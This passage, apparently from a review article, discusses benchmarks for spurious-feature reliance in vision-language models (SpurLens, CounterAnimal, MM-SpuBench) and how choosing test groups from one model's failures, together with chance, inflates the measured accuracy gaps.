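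A warning in the prompt about spurious features raised GPT-4o's anchor score from 16.1% to 41.9% in a separate run. Training on the misleading generated pictures had a larger effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on anchors with features it hadn't trained on, but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts for some of their ordinary performance. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to avoid the obvious answer, because that answer was wrong throughout the training examples.

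In MM-SpuBench, an older test, a model chooses the feature that best identifies an object from one essential feature and three spurious ones. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 73.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 88.7% after applying its correction method. But as Yang, Lee and colleagues object, a model can name one feature and use another to identify the object.

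### SpurLens and a different cue for every model

Hosseini and colleagues ask whether a particular object is in a picture. A fire hydrant and a road can each be present or absent, which gives the same four groups as one label and one attribute. Nobody has counted how often the two occur together in the pretraining data, so the researchers ask GPT-4 to list things that commonly appear with the object. They start with 32 suggestions and ask GPT-4 further questions to remove unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object.

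An object detector then ranks the pictures by how clearly each cue appears. SpurLens compares the model's answers on the 50 or 100 pictures at each end of the ranking and keeps the cue with the largest gap. The table gives averages over the objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The last two columns show how often a model reports an object that isn't there.

| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | False report, cue present | False report, cue absent |
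|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

In a revision, Hosseini and colleagues added Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026. Its recognition gap is smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO (10.5 points against 15.2) but larger on a set of ImageNet pictures (13.8 against 6.7). The researchers warn that their results can't be used to compare models directly, since each model has its own set of strongest cues.

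Selecting the largest gap also exaggerates it. Suppose a model recognises an object in 90% of pictures and none of 20 independent cues affects its accuracy. If each gap compares 100 pictures from each end of a cue's ranking, the largest of the 20 gaps would still average about 8 percentage points. Hosseini and colleagues therefore compared their results with a random baseline and report that the gaps are statistically significant. But as in CounterAnimal, pictures without the cue may be harder to recognise for other reasons.

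### Choosing the test by one model's failures

Wang and colleagues repeated the CounterAnimal selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which allows a direct check on this circularity. The table gives the drop from easy to hard groups, in percentage points.

| Model | Groups chosen by CLIP | Groups chosen by the ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (made the first choice) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
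| CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on DataComp | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (made the second choice) | 15.4 | 27.7 |

Each model performs worst on the groups chosen from its own failures. Of the two ViT-B/16 networks, the ImageNet version has the smaller drop when the groups are chosen from CLIP's failures, and the larger drop when they are chosen from the ResNet-50's. The finding that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP on CounterAnimal therefore depends partly on which model's failures were used to choose the groups. It doesn't show that ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds in general.

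Chance adds to the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 60% on each of five backgrounds, tested on 150 photographs of each, would still show an average gap of about 9 points between its best and worst measured accuracies. Caption wording also matters: with OpenAI's 80 caption templates, the drop for the CLIP model used to choose the groups fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points, and the researchers concluded that the selection had mainly overfitted the original caption.

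Failures carry over between models to some extent. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much each ImageNet category's accuracy depended on spurious cues in 89 models. Between pairs of models, this dependence had an average correlation of 0.69 across categories. One model's failures are therefore a reasonable guide to another's, but they won't reveal weaknesses that only the second model has.

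Automated searches make it practical to examine each model separately. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses automatic captions and language models, rather than labelled groups, to find unexpected associations in image-text models. To compare models fairly, testers could pool the failures of all the models, choose a fixed set of attributes, and then score every model on new pictures. They would still need to check, as the reviewers of SpuriVerse did, that each attribute is a bad reason for the answer and not just something that appears in the pictures a model gets wrong.
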